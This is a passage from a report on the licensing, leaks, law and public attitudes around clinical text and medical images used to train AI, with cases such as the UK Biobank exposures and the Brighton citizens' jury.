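In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from training data through models to finished software. They collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share both. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for the more popular models and checked that each project's code ran one. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models.

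Jewitt and colleagues used a program to compare the licences at each step and flag a conflict when the later licence dropped or contradicted a condition of the earlier one. For example, a model's licence might allow commercial use when the licence of its training data bans it. By these rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and an application were in conflict (128,568 of 362,424). They also applied two older sets of rules and got very different results.

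| Link | Conflicts by their own rules | By the European Commission's rules | By an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the gap in the middle row comes from licences written for AI models, which the older rules don't cover. These licences may forbid certain uses, and Jewitt and colleagues interpret them as requiring every application to pass the terms on. The program flagged a conflict if developers put a permissive licence on their application instead. These cases account for 85% of the conflicts between models and applications, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Some of these projects may contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, and a lawyer might not agree that their developers had relicensed anything.

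The step from dataset to model is more relevant to clinical reports, and the European rules gave a similar figure for it. Only 20.7% of non-commercial licences carried over to the model. CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K both restrict commercial use, so a company that found a permissively licensed model trained on their reports might have no warning of the restriction. Changing the model's licence could have fixed 78% of the conflicts at this step, but it can't remove a restriction on commercial use of the data.

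Jewitt and colleagues relied on the licence labels that uploaders chose, some of which are probably wrong. They also counted only licences their program could classify, which probably excluded custom contracts such as PhysioNet's.

### Copies and conflicting licences

*Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happens when users upload medical images to public sites. Its main example was ISIC, a set of skin images from competitions on detecting melanoma. In May 2024, the data science site Kaggle held 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC. They totalled 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the 38 gigabytes on ISIC's own website.

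Some ISIC images have a licence that lets anyone share them, so copying is not necessarily a breach. Some of the 640 datasets also contained cropped images or extra annotations rather than plain copies. But several versions with about 13,000 downloads gave no original source or licence. One person said they had uploaded a set of breast scans as "a backup".

Copies can also lose information that researchers need. Uploaders often keep only the images and disease labels, and drop the patient ID numbers. A developer may then train a model on one image of a patient and test it on another image of the same patient, which makes the model look better than it is.

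Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found a version of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face with no documentation or reference to its source. PhysioNet's agreement forbids users to share the original files, and people who got them from Hugging Face would not have signed it. If that version included the reports as well as the images, any identifiers de-identification had missed would have spread too.

Competition organisers can cause confusion about licensing before anyone copies the data. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, which set 458 tasks. Of the 398 tasks with licence information clear enough to assess, 80% had some inconsistency in their licence or access conditions.

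That figure mixes minor problems with serious ones. It includes cases where organisers required registration for data under a restrictive licence, or added a data use agreement to the licence. MIMIC-IV-Note does both, for good reasons. Reinke and colleagues classed 38% of tasks as potentially non-compliant, mostly because different documents gave different licences or because the reviewers could find no licence at all. Someone had reused or distributed data without meeting a basic condition, such as crediting the source, in only 2% of tasks.

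A more worrying result for patients is that the organisers of 40% of all tasks did not report how the data was de-identified. They may have done it properly, but users cannot tell.

A similar audit of clinical notes would be feasible. MIMIC notes mark each gap with three underscores, which would make copies fairly easy to find on public sites. Auditors could also list the published models whose developers say they trained on MIMIC and check how many are available outside PhysioNet.

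### Radiology records in AI tools at Weill Cornell

In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that people doing radiology research had put patient information into AI tools without the patients' permission. According to Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, the records came from Weill Cornell's imaging service and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. They included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times of care, diagnoses, treatment plans, and the names of clinicians and facilities, but not patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers or Social Security numbers.

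Leaving out the names did not de-identify the records, because the Safe Harbor list also covers dates and medical record numbers. A stranger could do little with a record number alone, but a hospital employee could look it up, and a thief could use another stolen file to match it to a name.

Weill Cornell learned of the problem on 6 September and published its notice on 5 November. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training. It found no evidence that unauthorised people had seen the information or that anyone had misused it.

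The case is relevant to open databases, although it did not involve one, because PhysioNet warns its users against the same behaviour and Weill Cornell's privacy policies had not prevented it. Uploading notes from MIMIC-IV-Note instead would have broken the data use agreement but exposed much less, because those notes have blanks in place of dates and clinicians' names, except where de-identification missed something.

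### UK Biobank files on GitHub

A much larger failure involved UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. It has approved more than 20,000 scientists to use the data, under contracts that their institutions sign. The data are mainly coded tables, scans and genetic sequences. In a report on its security, UK Biobank (2026) says it does not supply researchers with indirectly identifying information, such as rare occupations and free text in clinical notes. By that standard, it would withhold the invented discharge summary about the ferry captain even after software had removed every name.

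Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some UK Biobank users mistakenly uploaded participants' data with it. Rory Collins, then UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that staff first found such data online in 2022 and found more as journals encouraged more researchers to share code. On 14 March 2026, The Guardian reported that this had happened dozens of times. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

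The Guardian also tested whether it could find someone in the data. A volunteer gave the newspaper specific facts about her health, and it matched them to a UK Biobank record. Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself, and that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) accused the charity of downplaying the exposure and argued that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification.

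Collins is right that the match required private knowledge of one person, but a relative, colleague or former partner may have that knowledge and could use it without her consent. The test confirms that linkage can work on these files, although a single match can't show how many of the 400,000 people would be as easy to find.

UK Biobank has since made data security training mandatory and built a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it. UK Biobank also searches public code sites every day. People who use MIMIC could make the same mistake, because PhysioNet requires them to share the code behind their published results. Programmers often work in notebook files that save the output of each step beside the code, so sharing a notebook could publish any clinical note displayed in it.

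### The listings on Alibaba

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary results that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One of the three had data on 500,000 people, according to *UK*, a Deutsche Welle news report (Hallam, 2026).

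Staff posed as a buyer for that listing and received screenshots. Participant codes can show which research project received a dataset, and UK Biobank traced the data to a hospital in Changsha, China. The hospital said a postgraduate researcher had used a colleague's account. A second hospital said a temporary employee had done the same. The third case was still unexplained in June. A screenshot in the listing pointed to one hospital's project, but the data the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project.

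UK Biobank acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them. It believes nobody bought the data, but a contractor working for it obtained an extract connected with one of the listings.

The records appear to have come from a secure platform. Since 2024, UK Biobank had stopped most researchers from downloading participants' data, but researchers could still download the results of their analyses without anyone checking them. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it, which the block on the original files did not prevent.

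The low risk that Ford and colleagues calculated for notes in a secure environment therefore depends on someone checking what users take out. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, and planned an automated system for 2027. Checking the results of research on notes could be even harder, because a passage from a real note could pass as an example for a research paper, whereas a table with a row for every participant is easy to distinguish from a statistical summary.

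Alibaba took the listings down, with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to the three listings, notified the data protection regulator and began writing to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 of them had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

UK Biobank also closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April, which ended analyses midway and threatened thesis deadlines. The reopening will still be under way in December, when University of Manchester users will meet to discuss its stages, according to the university's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

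### Why this matters for collections of notes

PhysioNet relies on much the same safeguards as UK Biobank, which was stricter in some respects because it approved each project and made institutions report every year. A researcher could still have borrowed a colleague's account if the database had held notes instead of tables.

A leak of clinical notes could cause different harm from a leak of coded tables. Notes are more likely to contain a surname that de-identification missed, or an account of an accident that a neighbour would recognise. But a typical MIMIC note covers one hospital stay, while UK Biobank's records can follow a person for many years.

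A leak from MIMIC would also be harder to trace. Every user downloads the same files, so a leaked copy would not show which user it came from. PhysioNet could give each user different surrogate names, but then anyone who compared two copies could identify real names that the software had missed, because those would be the same in both while the surrogates differed. Adding a few invented notes to each user's copy, with a different set for each user, would be safer.

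UK Biobank also warns that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce them. A check only for tables or text would not detect records exported in a model's weights.

### Correcting a report after release

A hospital that finds a patient's name in a released report also has to deal with the copies other people have downloaded, and UK Biobank's experience suggests that this is hard. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download UK Biobank data before the rules changed in 2024. In June 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies, despite reminders. Some had probably deleted the data without replying, but UK Biobank could not tell which.

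UK Biobank's contract required deletion and allowed audits. Without a deletion clause, a correction to MIMIC would depend largely on users' willingness to delete the old version. Unofficial copies, such as those on Kaggle, would stay uncorrected unless someone updated them. A model trained on the earlier version could also still contain a name that the correction removed.

Publishing a correction can draw attention to the name it removes. Anyone with both versions of a collection can compare them with ordinary software, and if only one line has changed, the name is easy to find. A hospital could make this harder by changing many harmless details in the same update, for example by replacing surrogates throughout the collection. It could also contact users privately before announcing anything, which is possible with credentialed access but not with an open download.

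MIMIC's blanks would hide a change less well than surrogates, because every other blank would look the same in both versions. The hospital could instead withdraw several hundred notes at once and return most of them later. Either way, it would need to tell the patient what had happened, which requires a record linking each released note to the original.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

UK Biobank's risk adviser concluded that the charity might never have known about the Xianyu listings without the anonymous email. The charity already had systems to detect exposed data, including a contractor that monitored the internet, but none had raised an alarm.

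Institutions that do find a problem may take months to do so. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Notice of Data Incident* describes how a staff member accidentally put a file of patients' laboratory data on an internet platform in about August 2023. On 8 March 2024, the hospital found evidence that strangers might have opened or copied it. The file did not come from a research database, but a misplaced file of notes could go unnoticed in the same way.

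The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on how many breaches occur and on what share of them someone detects:

true breaches = recorded breaches / share detected

The number of recorded breaches is not enough to work out how many users have broken the rules without the detection rate. Suppose a database has 20,000 users, its managers know of ten breaches, and no user has committed more than one. If the managers detect every breach, 0.05% of users have broken the rules. If they detect only one in 50, there have been 500 breaches and 2.5% of users have broken the rules.

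Comparisons between databases have the same weakness. UK Biobank searches code sites every day, so it will find more exposed files than an organisation that never looks, even if UK Biobank's users are more careful. Hospitals face this problem too. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that UK National Health Service trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 to the regulator. Monitoring varied between trusts, so a low count could mean good behaviour or little checking. The regulator's figures alone would also leave out about 86% of the cases the trusts had investigated.

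Random audits would give a much better estimate of the failure rate than a count of complaints. A provider could choose 100 institutions at random and ask each to show where it keeps the data and who can open it. If all 100 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. UK Biobank plans to audit deletions according to risk, which should find more breaches for the same effort. The results would probably overstate the failure rate at other institutions, because such an audit concentrates on those most likely to have failed.

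## How the law treats de-identified reports and models trained on them

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, which is to take data out of the reach of privacy law. US and European law differ on when that happens. A US hospital that follows one of HIPAA's two de-identification procedures can treat the resulting reports as outside the Privacy Rule. In the European Union, privacy law applies as long as someone could realistically identify a patient, even if the hospital has followed a set de-identification procedure.

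### HIPAA after de-identification

Once a hospital has properly de-identified its notes, HIPAA lets anyone copy them, sell them or train a model on them. If a hospital re-identifies a note, the note becomes PHI again and the hospital must protect it. An AI company or university laboratory that re-identifies a note is usually outside HIPAA, which applies only to healthcare organisations and their contractors.

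Safe Harbor makes no allowance for mistakes, so on a strict reading a summary that still contains the patient's surname is still PHI and the hospital should not have released it. None of the software in published tests finds every identifier, so a very large Safe Harbor release probably includes some notes with missed identifiers. Expert Determination fits software better, because the expert can accept a stated error rate, as Providence's did. A hospital that discovers a missed name generally has to notify the patient within 60 days, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

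HIPAA also has a middle category, the limited data set, which may keep dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes but is still PHI. A hospital may share it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and only with recipients who sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

The federal position has been stable. In July 2026, HHS still described the same two routes to de-identification, in guidance from 2012. According to HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, HHS signalled in January that it intended to finish revising the Privacy Rule. The revision mainly concerns patients' access to their records and care coordination, so it is unlikely to affect de-identified notes.

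The Privacy Rule doesn't mention trained models, but it covers PHI in any form or medium. A hospital that published a model like Yale's, which reproduced names from its training records, would therefore probably be disclosing PHI. A model trained only on properly de-identified notes contains no PHI, so HIPAA allows its developer to sell it.

### State bans on re-identification

California filled part of the gap in 2020 with AB 713, which forbids any business or person to re-identify, or try to re-identify, patient information de-identified under HIPAA. The law makes exceptions for treatment, public health and research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. A hospital may also hire someone to test its own de-identified notes by trying to re-identify the patients, provided the contract bans any other use of the results and requires the tester to return or destroy them.

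AB 713 also requires a contract to sell or license de-identified patient information to state that it includes such information and that re-identification is illegal, if either party lives or does business in California. The recipient may pass the data on only to people who accept terms at least as strict. The main weakness of a data use agreement is that it binds only those who sign it. AB 713's ban on re-identification helps with this because it applies to everyone under the state's jurisdiction.

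AB 713's ban on re-identification is hard to enforce. Patients cannot sue under it when someone re-identifies them, so they depend on the state to act, and a person who matches notes to names on their own computer leaves little evidence. Texas also bans re-identification, but many states' general privacy laws exempt health data de-identified under HIPAA. In a state with no ban, a stranger who finds leaked MIMIC notes may not break any specific law by working out who the patients are.

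### The Data Security Program

The strictest federal limit on sharing de-identified notes comes from national security law. Since 8 April 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", which are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts transfers to "covered persons", such as companies majority-owned from those countries.

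The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) emphasises that the rule applies to bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified or encrypted". The government is concerned that a foreign state could combine such data with other sources to identify people.

For health data, "bulk" means more than 10,000 US persons within 12 months. The threshold is 1,000 for biometric identifiers and precise location, according to Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*. MIMIC-IV-Note, whose discharge summaries cover 145,915 patients, is well above the health threshold, as are CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K.

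Free academic sharing is less clearly a banned transaction. The main prohibition covers "data brokerage", which means selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial dealings, and PhysioNet charges its users nothing. The rule also excludes data that is already lawfully available to the public, for example in unrestricted repositories. It may therefore restrict a hospital that checks its users' identities more than one whose notes anyone can already download.

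PhysioNet took the cautious view. In July 2025, according to its *2025 News* (2025), it began blocking users with internet addresses or affiliations in the six countries, and covered persons elsewhere, from certain controlled-access datasets. It also pointed to similar restrictions from its funder, the US National Institutes of Health. By late November 2026, PhysioNet had announced no change to these limits. Under the federal rule, citizenship alone doesn't determine who is affected. A Chinese citizen working in Boston normally counts as a US person, while a German citizen living and working in Shanghai could be a covered person.

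The rule also covers sales to other countries. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has a separate section on deals that could lead to onward transfer, so a US company that licenses bulk health data to a German one must get a contractual promise that the buyer will not resell the data to a country of concern.

Trained models can also fall under the rule. In one of the rule's examples, a US developer trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to covered persons. The sale is prohibited if the developer knew, or should have known, that users could prompt the chatbot to reveal the training data. It would be hard for a developer who has seen a model reproduce passages from the notes it was trained on to claim not to have known this.

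### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data have codes or false names in place of real ones, but someone keeps the information needed to reverse the change. They remain personal data for anyone who can reverse it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to any identifiable person.

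A hospital can share notes that are still personal data only if it has a legal basis and meets one of the special exemptions for health data, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research with safeguards. It also needs a legal basis for anonymising the notes, because that counts as processing them.

European courts decide whether a person is identifiable by considering the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. A method doesn't count if it is illegal, impossible, or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so that the real likelihood of identification is insignificant.

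In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whose means of identifying people count. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about this. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set the annulment aside.

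The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Notes could therefore be personal data for the hospital that holds the originals and anonymous for a laboratory that receives coded copies. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and it knew who had written them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to share coded notes should tell patients, even if the recipient could never identify them.

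### How regulators would apply the test to notes

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, adopted draft guidance after the ruling. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), would replace a 2014 opinion and was open for comments until 30 October. It isn't binding, but regulators will probably follow much of it.

Under its three criteria, data are safely anonymous if no record has a unique combination of details, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can use the data to infer something new about a particular person. Most discharge summaries would fail the first criterion. Wu and colleagues found that even their medication sections are nearly always unique. Notes that fail a criterion aren't automatically personal data, but the hospital then has to examine whether someone could use the unique details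 to identify the patient.

Depending on the circumstances, a hospital may have to consider rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals as possible attackers. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to re-identify patients, and notes that AI agents are likely to reduce the time and cost of doing so. None of the re-identification experiments on notes tested a neighbour or a journalist, so a hospital cannot rely on those experiments to rule out either.

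Several other points in the draft matter for databases like MIMIC:

- A promise in a contract is not a legal prohibition. It can support technical protections, but a data use agreement cannot make identifiable notes anonymous.
- Even a legal prohibition counts for less if people have broken it in comparable situations.
- A mixed dataset counts as personal data unless the holder separates the identifiable records from the rest. One recognisable ferry captain could bring the whole collection under the GDPR.
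- An attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person, but the attacker must have enough confidence in the answer to treat that person differently.

The last point affects how much weight a regulator might give the NYU experiment, whose simulated attacker could not tell which answers were right. The draft gives a similar example, in which an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell whose it is, and the EDPB concludes that this does not breach the inference criterion. Sweeney's newspaper matches would be much more serious, because when only one record matched, the attacker had good reason to believe the match was correct.

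Under the draft, hospitals also should not describe data as "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it, although American institutions routinely use the term for notes that carry a small remaining risk of re-identification.

### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim that it is anonymous, the developer has to show that anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract training patients' personal data from the model itself or obtain it through prompts, even by accident. Regulators judge each case on evidence such as the steps taken to limit memorisation and the results of extraction and membership inference tests.

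The 2026 draft suggests a way to distinguish memorisation from medical knowledge. The developer trains one model on the full set of notes and another on the same set without Mr. Graves's, then asks both about him. If palpitations are equally likely to appear in both models' answers, the answer came from general knowledge and reveals nothing about his record. If they appear only in the answer from the model trained on the full set, that answer drew on his notes. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the probabilities of the two models' answers can differ.

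Retraining a large model for every patient would be far too expensive, so a practical substitute is to compare patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The depression test by Stibbe and colleagues found no real difference between the two groups, which would support a claim of anonymity. The Stanford and MIT result would be strong evidence against such a claim.

For a model trained on de-identified notes, the legal outcome also depends on whether the text it copies could identify anyone. Me-LLaMA repeated passages from de-identified MIMIC notes. A stock phrase about a normal chest X-ray is not personal data, but a passage about the ferry captain might be.

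If a model is not anonymous, anyone in the EU who hosts it may have duties under the GDPR, such as responding when patients ask to have their data erased. Removing one patient's data from a model's weights is much harder than deleting a file. Under the opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should also check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer used personal data unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use.

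Publishing a case report does not exempt it from the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, confirms that the GDPR applies when developers collect personal data from websites, and recommends that they first consider synthetic data. A Creative Commons licence on a case report does not remove GDPR obligations.

### The Digital Omnibus

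In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes three sentences that the proposal would add to the definition. Under them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have made it easier for a laboratory to pass on coded notes. But under the EDPB's draft, notes can become personal data for the laboratory if it is likely to send them to someone who can identify the patients.

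Member states rejected the change. The Council of the EU announced their agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments there on the privacy rules alone. In May, the EU institutions reached a provisional deal on a separate part of the package, on the AI Act, as Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. As of December 2026, the GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed.

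The Council's text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* and argues that companies' commercial interests would generally outweigh people's rights. It mainly criticizes the use of social media posts, chats and similar data. Clinical notes have more protection, because a company's legitimate interest does not justify using health data without a separate exemption. However, the Council also wants to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, so the final wording could matter for hospitals.

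### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, a separate law, will create a common route to health records for research. It came into force in March 2025, but under its original timetable, research access to most kinds of data begins in March 2029, and access to genetic data and some other categories begins in March 2031.

A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Applicants must state their purpose and, if they want pseudonymised records, explain why anonymous data would not be enough. The body normally has three months to decide, and a permit can last up to ten years. Companies can apply on the same terms as universities because the law restricts purposes rather than types of user. Training, testing and evaluating algorithms is permitted when it forms part of health research meant to benefit patients, health professionals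 or health services. Advertising and setting insurance terms are prohibited.

Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal data. Whether a model is anonymous therefore seems to matter in practice, since a model that can reproduce identifiable passages would have to stay inside. The regulation also forbids users to re-identify patients, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. This legal ban should carry more weight than a contractual promise in the European test of identifiability.

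Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. Member states may override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. An opt-out applies to permits granted afterwards, so a developer already training a model under an earlier permit would not have to start again.

### The same summaries in Boston and Munich

Suppose a hospital removes every listed identifier from copies of 100,000 discharge summaries, including Mr. Graves's, but leaves in the phrase about the town's last ferry captain. It also keeps the originals. The table compares the hospital's legal position under HIPAA if it is in Boston and under the GDPR if it is in Munich.

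| What the hospital does | In Boston | In Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the notes on the open web | Allowed, unless it knows the phrase could identify him | The notes are personal data, because people in the town could recognise him |
| Gives an independent university access in a secure environment | Allowed, with no agreement required | Possibly anonymous for the university, but personal data for the hospital |
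| Pays a company to train a model for it | Allowed, because the notes are no longer PHI | Personal data for both the hospital and the company |
| Publishes a model that can repeat the captain's story | Allowed | Probably a disclosure of personal data |

If a reviewer at the Boston hospital notices the phrase and realises that it identifies one man, the hospital has to remove it, as in HHS's example of the university president. If nobody notices, the release can be lawful even though the whole town could identify him. The Data Security Program would still apply, so the hospital could not sell the notes, or a model that reproduces them, to a buyer in China.

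In Munich, the law treats identical files differently for the university and the company. The university decides for itself how to use the notes, so a regulator would consider whether its own staff could identify the patients. They did not treat the patients, but a web search might identify the ferry captain within a minute, so the hospital would be wise to delete that phrase before sharing the notes. The company works on the hospital's instructions, and the hospital can identify every patient, so the notes are personal data for the company as well as the hospital.

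Publishing the university's model would widen the test again, from the approved users who can prompt it in the secure environment to everyone who might download the weights, including Mr. Graves's neighbours. A model that outputs only diagnosis codes could probably still pass, but one that writes whole summaries would need strong evidence from extraction tests.

If the Munich university downloaded the Boston hospital's notes, it would have to assess for itself whether anyone in them was identifiable, because the GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the patients live. The hospital's compliance with Safe Harbor would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the question.

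## Surveys of patients and the dispute over consent and sale

US law lets a hospital share properly de-identified notes without asking patients, and few researchers have asked patients whether they would agree. In a 2025 review, Elizabeth Ford and colleagues found only a few studies on what people think about research with free text. One of them was a citizens' jury that Ford had run several years earlier.

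### A citizens' jury in Brighton

A citizens' jury brings a small group together for several days to hear evidence, question witnesses and vote. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a jury of 18 people from around Brighton, on the south coast of England. The organisers chose them from 227 applicants to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and to reflect the range of public views on sharing medical records. Each juror received £300 for the three days. The jurors tried anonymising a health record and heard from seven witnesses, including a researcher who argued for sharing free text and a confidentiality campaigner who argued for caution.

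The main questions concerned Tom, an invented 43-year-old with signs of diabetes who later starts hearing voices. The local university wants his records, and those of similar patients, for research. Jurors voted on whether Tom's GP practice and mental health trust should release them. An opt-out gives the university a patient's records unless the patient objects, while an opt-in requires the patient to agree first.

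| Records requested | Yes | Only if patients can opt out | Only if patients can opt in | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data on diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text on diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text on hearing voices | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Half as many jurors said yes outright to sharing free text as to sharing coded data, but nobody refused. Those who explained the difference mostly said that text was more sensitive, could mention other people or could leak more easily. The votes on mental health text were the same as those on diabetes text, although earlier research found that people consider mental health information especially sensitive.

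The jury came closest to AI training when it considered using anonymised notes to develop a program that would code other patients' records. This was the only one of five ways of processing text that all 18 jurors supported, ten of them strongly. But such a program produces codes, and the jury met before the release of ChatGPT, so its members were probably not thinking of a chatbot that could repeat a passage from Tom's notes.

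At the end, none of the 18 jurors opposed using free text for health research. With a sample that small, up to about 17% (3/18) of similarly informed people could still oppose it. That estimate assumes a random sample, but most of the jurors had answered an advertisement on a jobs website.

### How wording and information change the answers

Only 22% of jurors said yes outright to sharing free text, but 89% would accept sharing it without asking each patient first if patients could opt out. News reports could therefore give very different impressions of the same vote, depending on which figure they used. A survey that offered only "yes" and "no" would not have recorded the opt-out condition.

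Before and after the jury, members also answered a question from a 2016 Ipsos MORI poll, which asked how willing they were to let medical researchers study their records. The question specified that researchers would not receive names, dates of birth, addresses or contact details, but it did not mention free text, AI, companies or the chance that someone could still identify them. Adding any of these might change the answers. In earlier studies that Ford and colleagues cite, people were more comfortable with researchers turning their records into "figures for doing stats" than with researchers "having everything in there".

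The number of jurors willing to share their own records rose from 15 to all 18. Seven became more willing and five became less willing. The totals imply that all five went from "very" to "fairly" willing, and that one juror went from unwilling to very willing. Hearing the evidence seems to have made some enthusiasts more cautious and reassured the sceptics. The choice of evidence also matters, and three jurors thought the information they heard favoured using free text.

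A jury can show what people might accept once they understand a policy, but most patients never spend three days on the subject. An ordinary survey shows what they think now, and a hospital that relied only on the jury could still adopt a policy that surprised them.

The jury's results also apply only to university research, because the organisers left out commercial use. Recent opt-outs in England suggest that a company's involvement matters to some people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that about 60,000 more people opted out of NHS data sharing in four months. A health minister, James Frith, linked this to mistrust of Palantir, a US company that supplies data software to the NHS. The increase, about one in every thousand people in England, is weak evidence about the sale of notes, because Palantir does not buy patients'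 records and the count doesn't include people's reasons.

Consent means that a particular person agrees to a particular use after learning what it involves, so even strong support in a survey is not consent. The eighteen jurors in Brighton could not consent for anyone else, and two of them wanted every patient to decide individually. The jury also suggested safeguards, such as telling patients who would use their text and for what purpose. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the jurors meant these as advice or as conditions. If they were conditions, a hospital that ignored them could not claim the jury's support.

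### Stewardship, access and permission

Larson and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that once doctors have used clinical data to treat the patient, the data have served their main purpose and should be a public good that benefits future patients. On this view, nobody owns the data in the usual sense, and everyone with access is a steward who must protect patients' privacy and make the data widely available. Patients, they argue, have a duty to contribute because they benefit from a system that learns from its patients. Larson and colleagues consider consent unnecessary when getting it would be too costly or burdensome, as long as someone enforces the ethical rules.

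Roger Mark, one of PhysioNet's founders, similarly wanted researchers all over the world to have access, and MIMIC made this largely possible without asking patients. The strongest argument for broad access is that withholding data also does harm. *The Potential of Research Drawing on Clinical Free Text to Bring Benefits* (2021), a review of UK research, argues that policy debates have neglected this harm, and that failing to share data could lead to deaths by slowing research. The harm is harder to see than a privacy breach because nobody can identify the patients an abandoned study would have saved.

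Many British doctors use "stewardship" in a very different sense. Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London, writes in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that for most GPs it has meant recording information faithfully and "sharing nothing without consent". Larson and colleagues would say that a steward who refused to share useful data was failing in part of the job.

In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential wants the NHS to follow each patient's choice: "Use the data of those who want it used". It also asks the NHS to show patients in its app how it uses data about them. The group thinks researchers should take only their findings out of a secure environment and leave behind any large model that might contain patient data.

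An opt-in gives patients the most control but can make research much less useful. If only a fifth of patients agreed, a database that would have included 50 patients with a disease would include about ten, and those ten might differ from the rest in age, health or education. The Brighton jurors raised this problem, which helps explain why most of them preferred an opt-out.

An opt-out protects only people who know about it. A hospital also has to offer it before releasing the data, because it cannot reliably recall copies that users have downloaded. Unless Beth Israel Deaconess let patients opt out, its waiver of consent for MIMIC would have satisfied only the four jurors who said yes outright. Even those four were considering a request from one local university, whereas MIMIC is open to approved users in most of the world.

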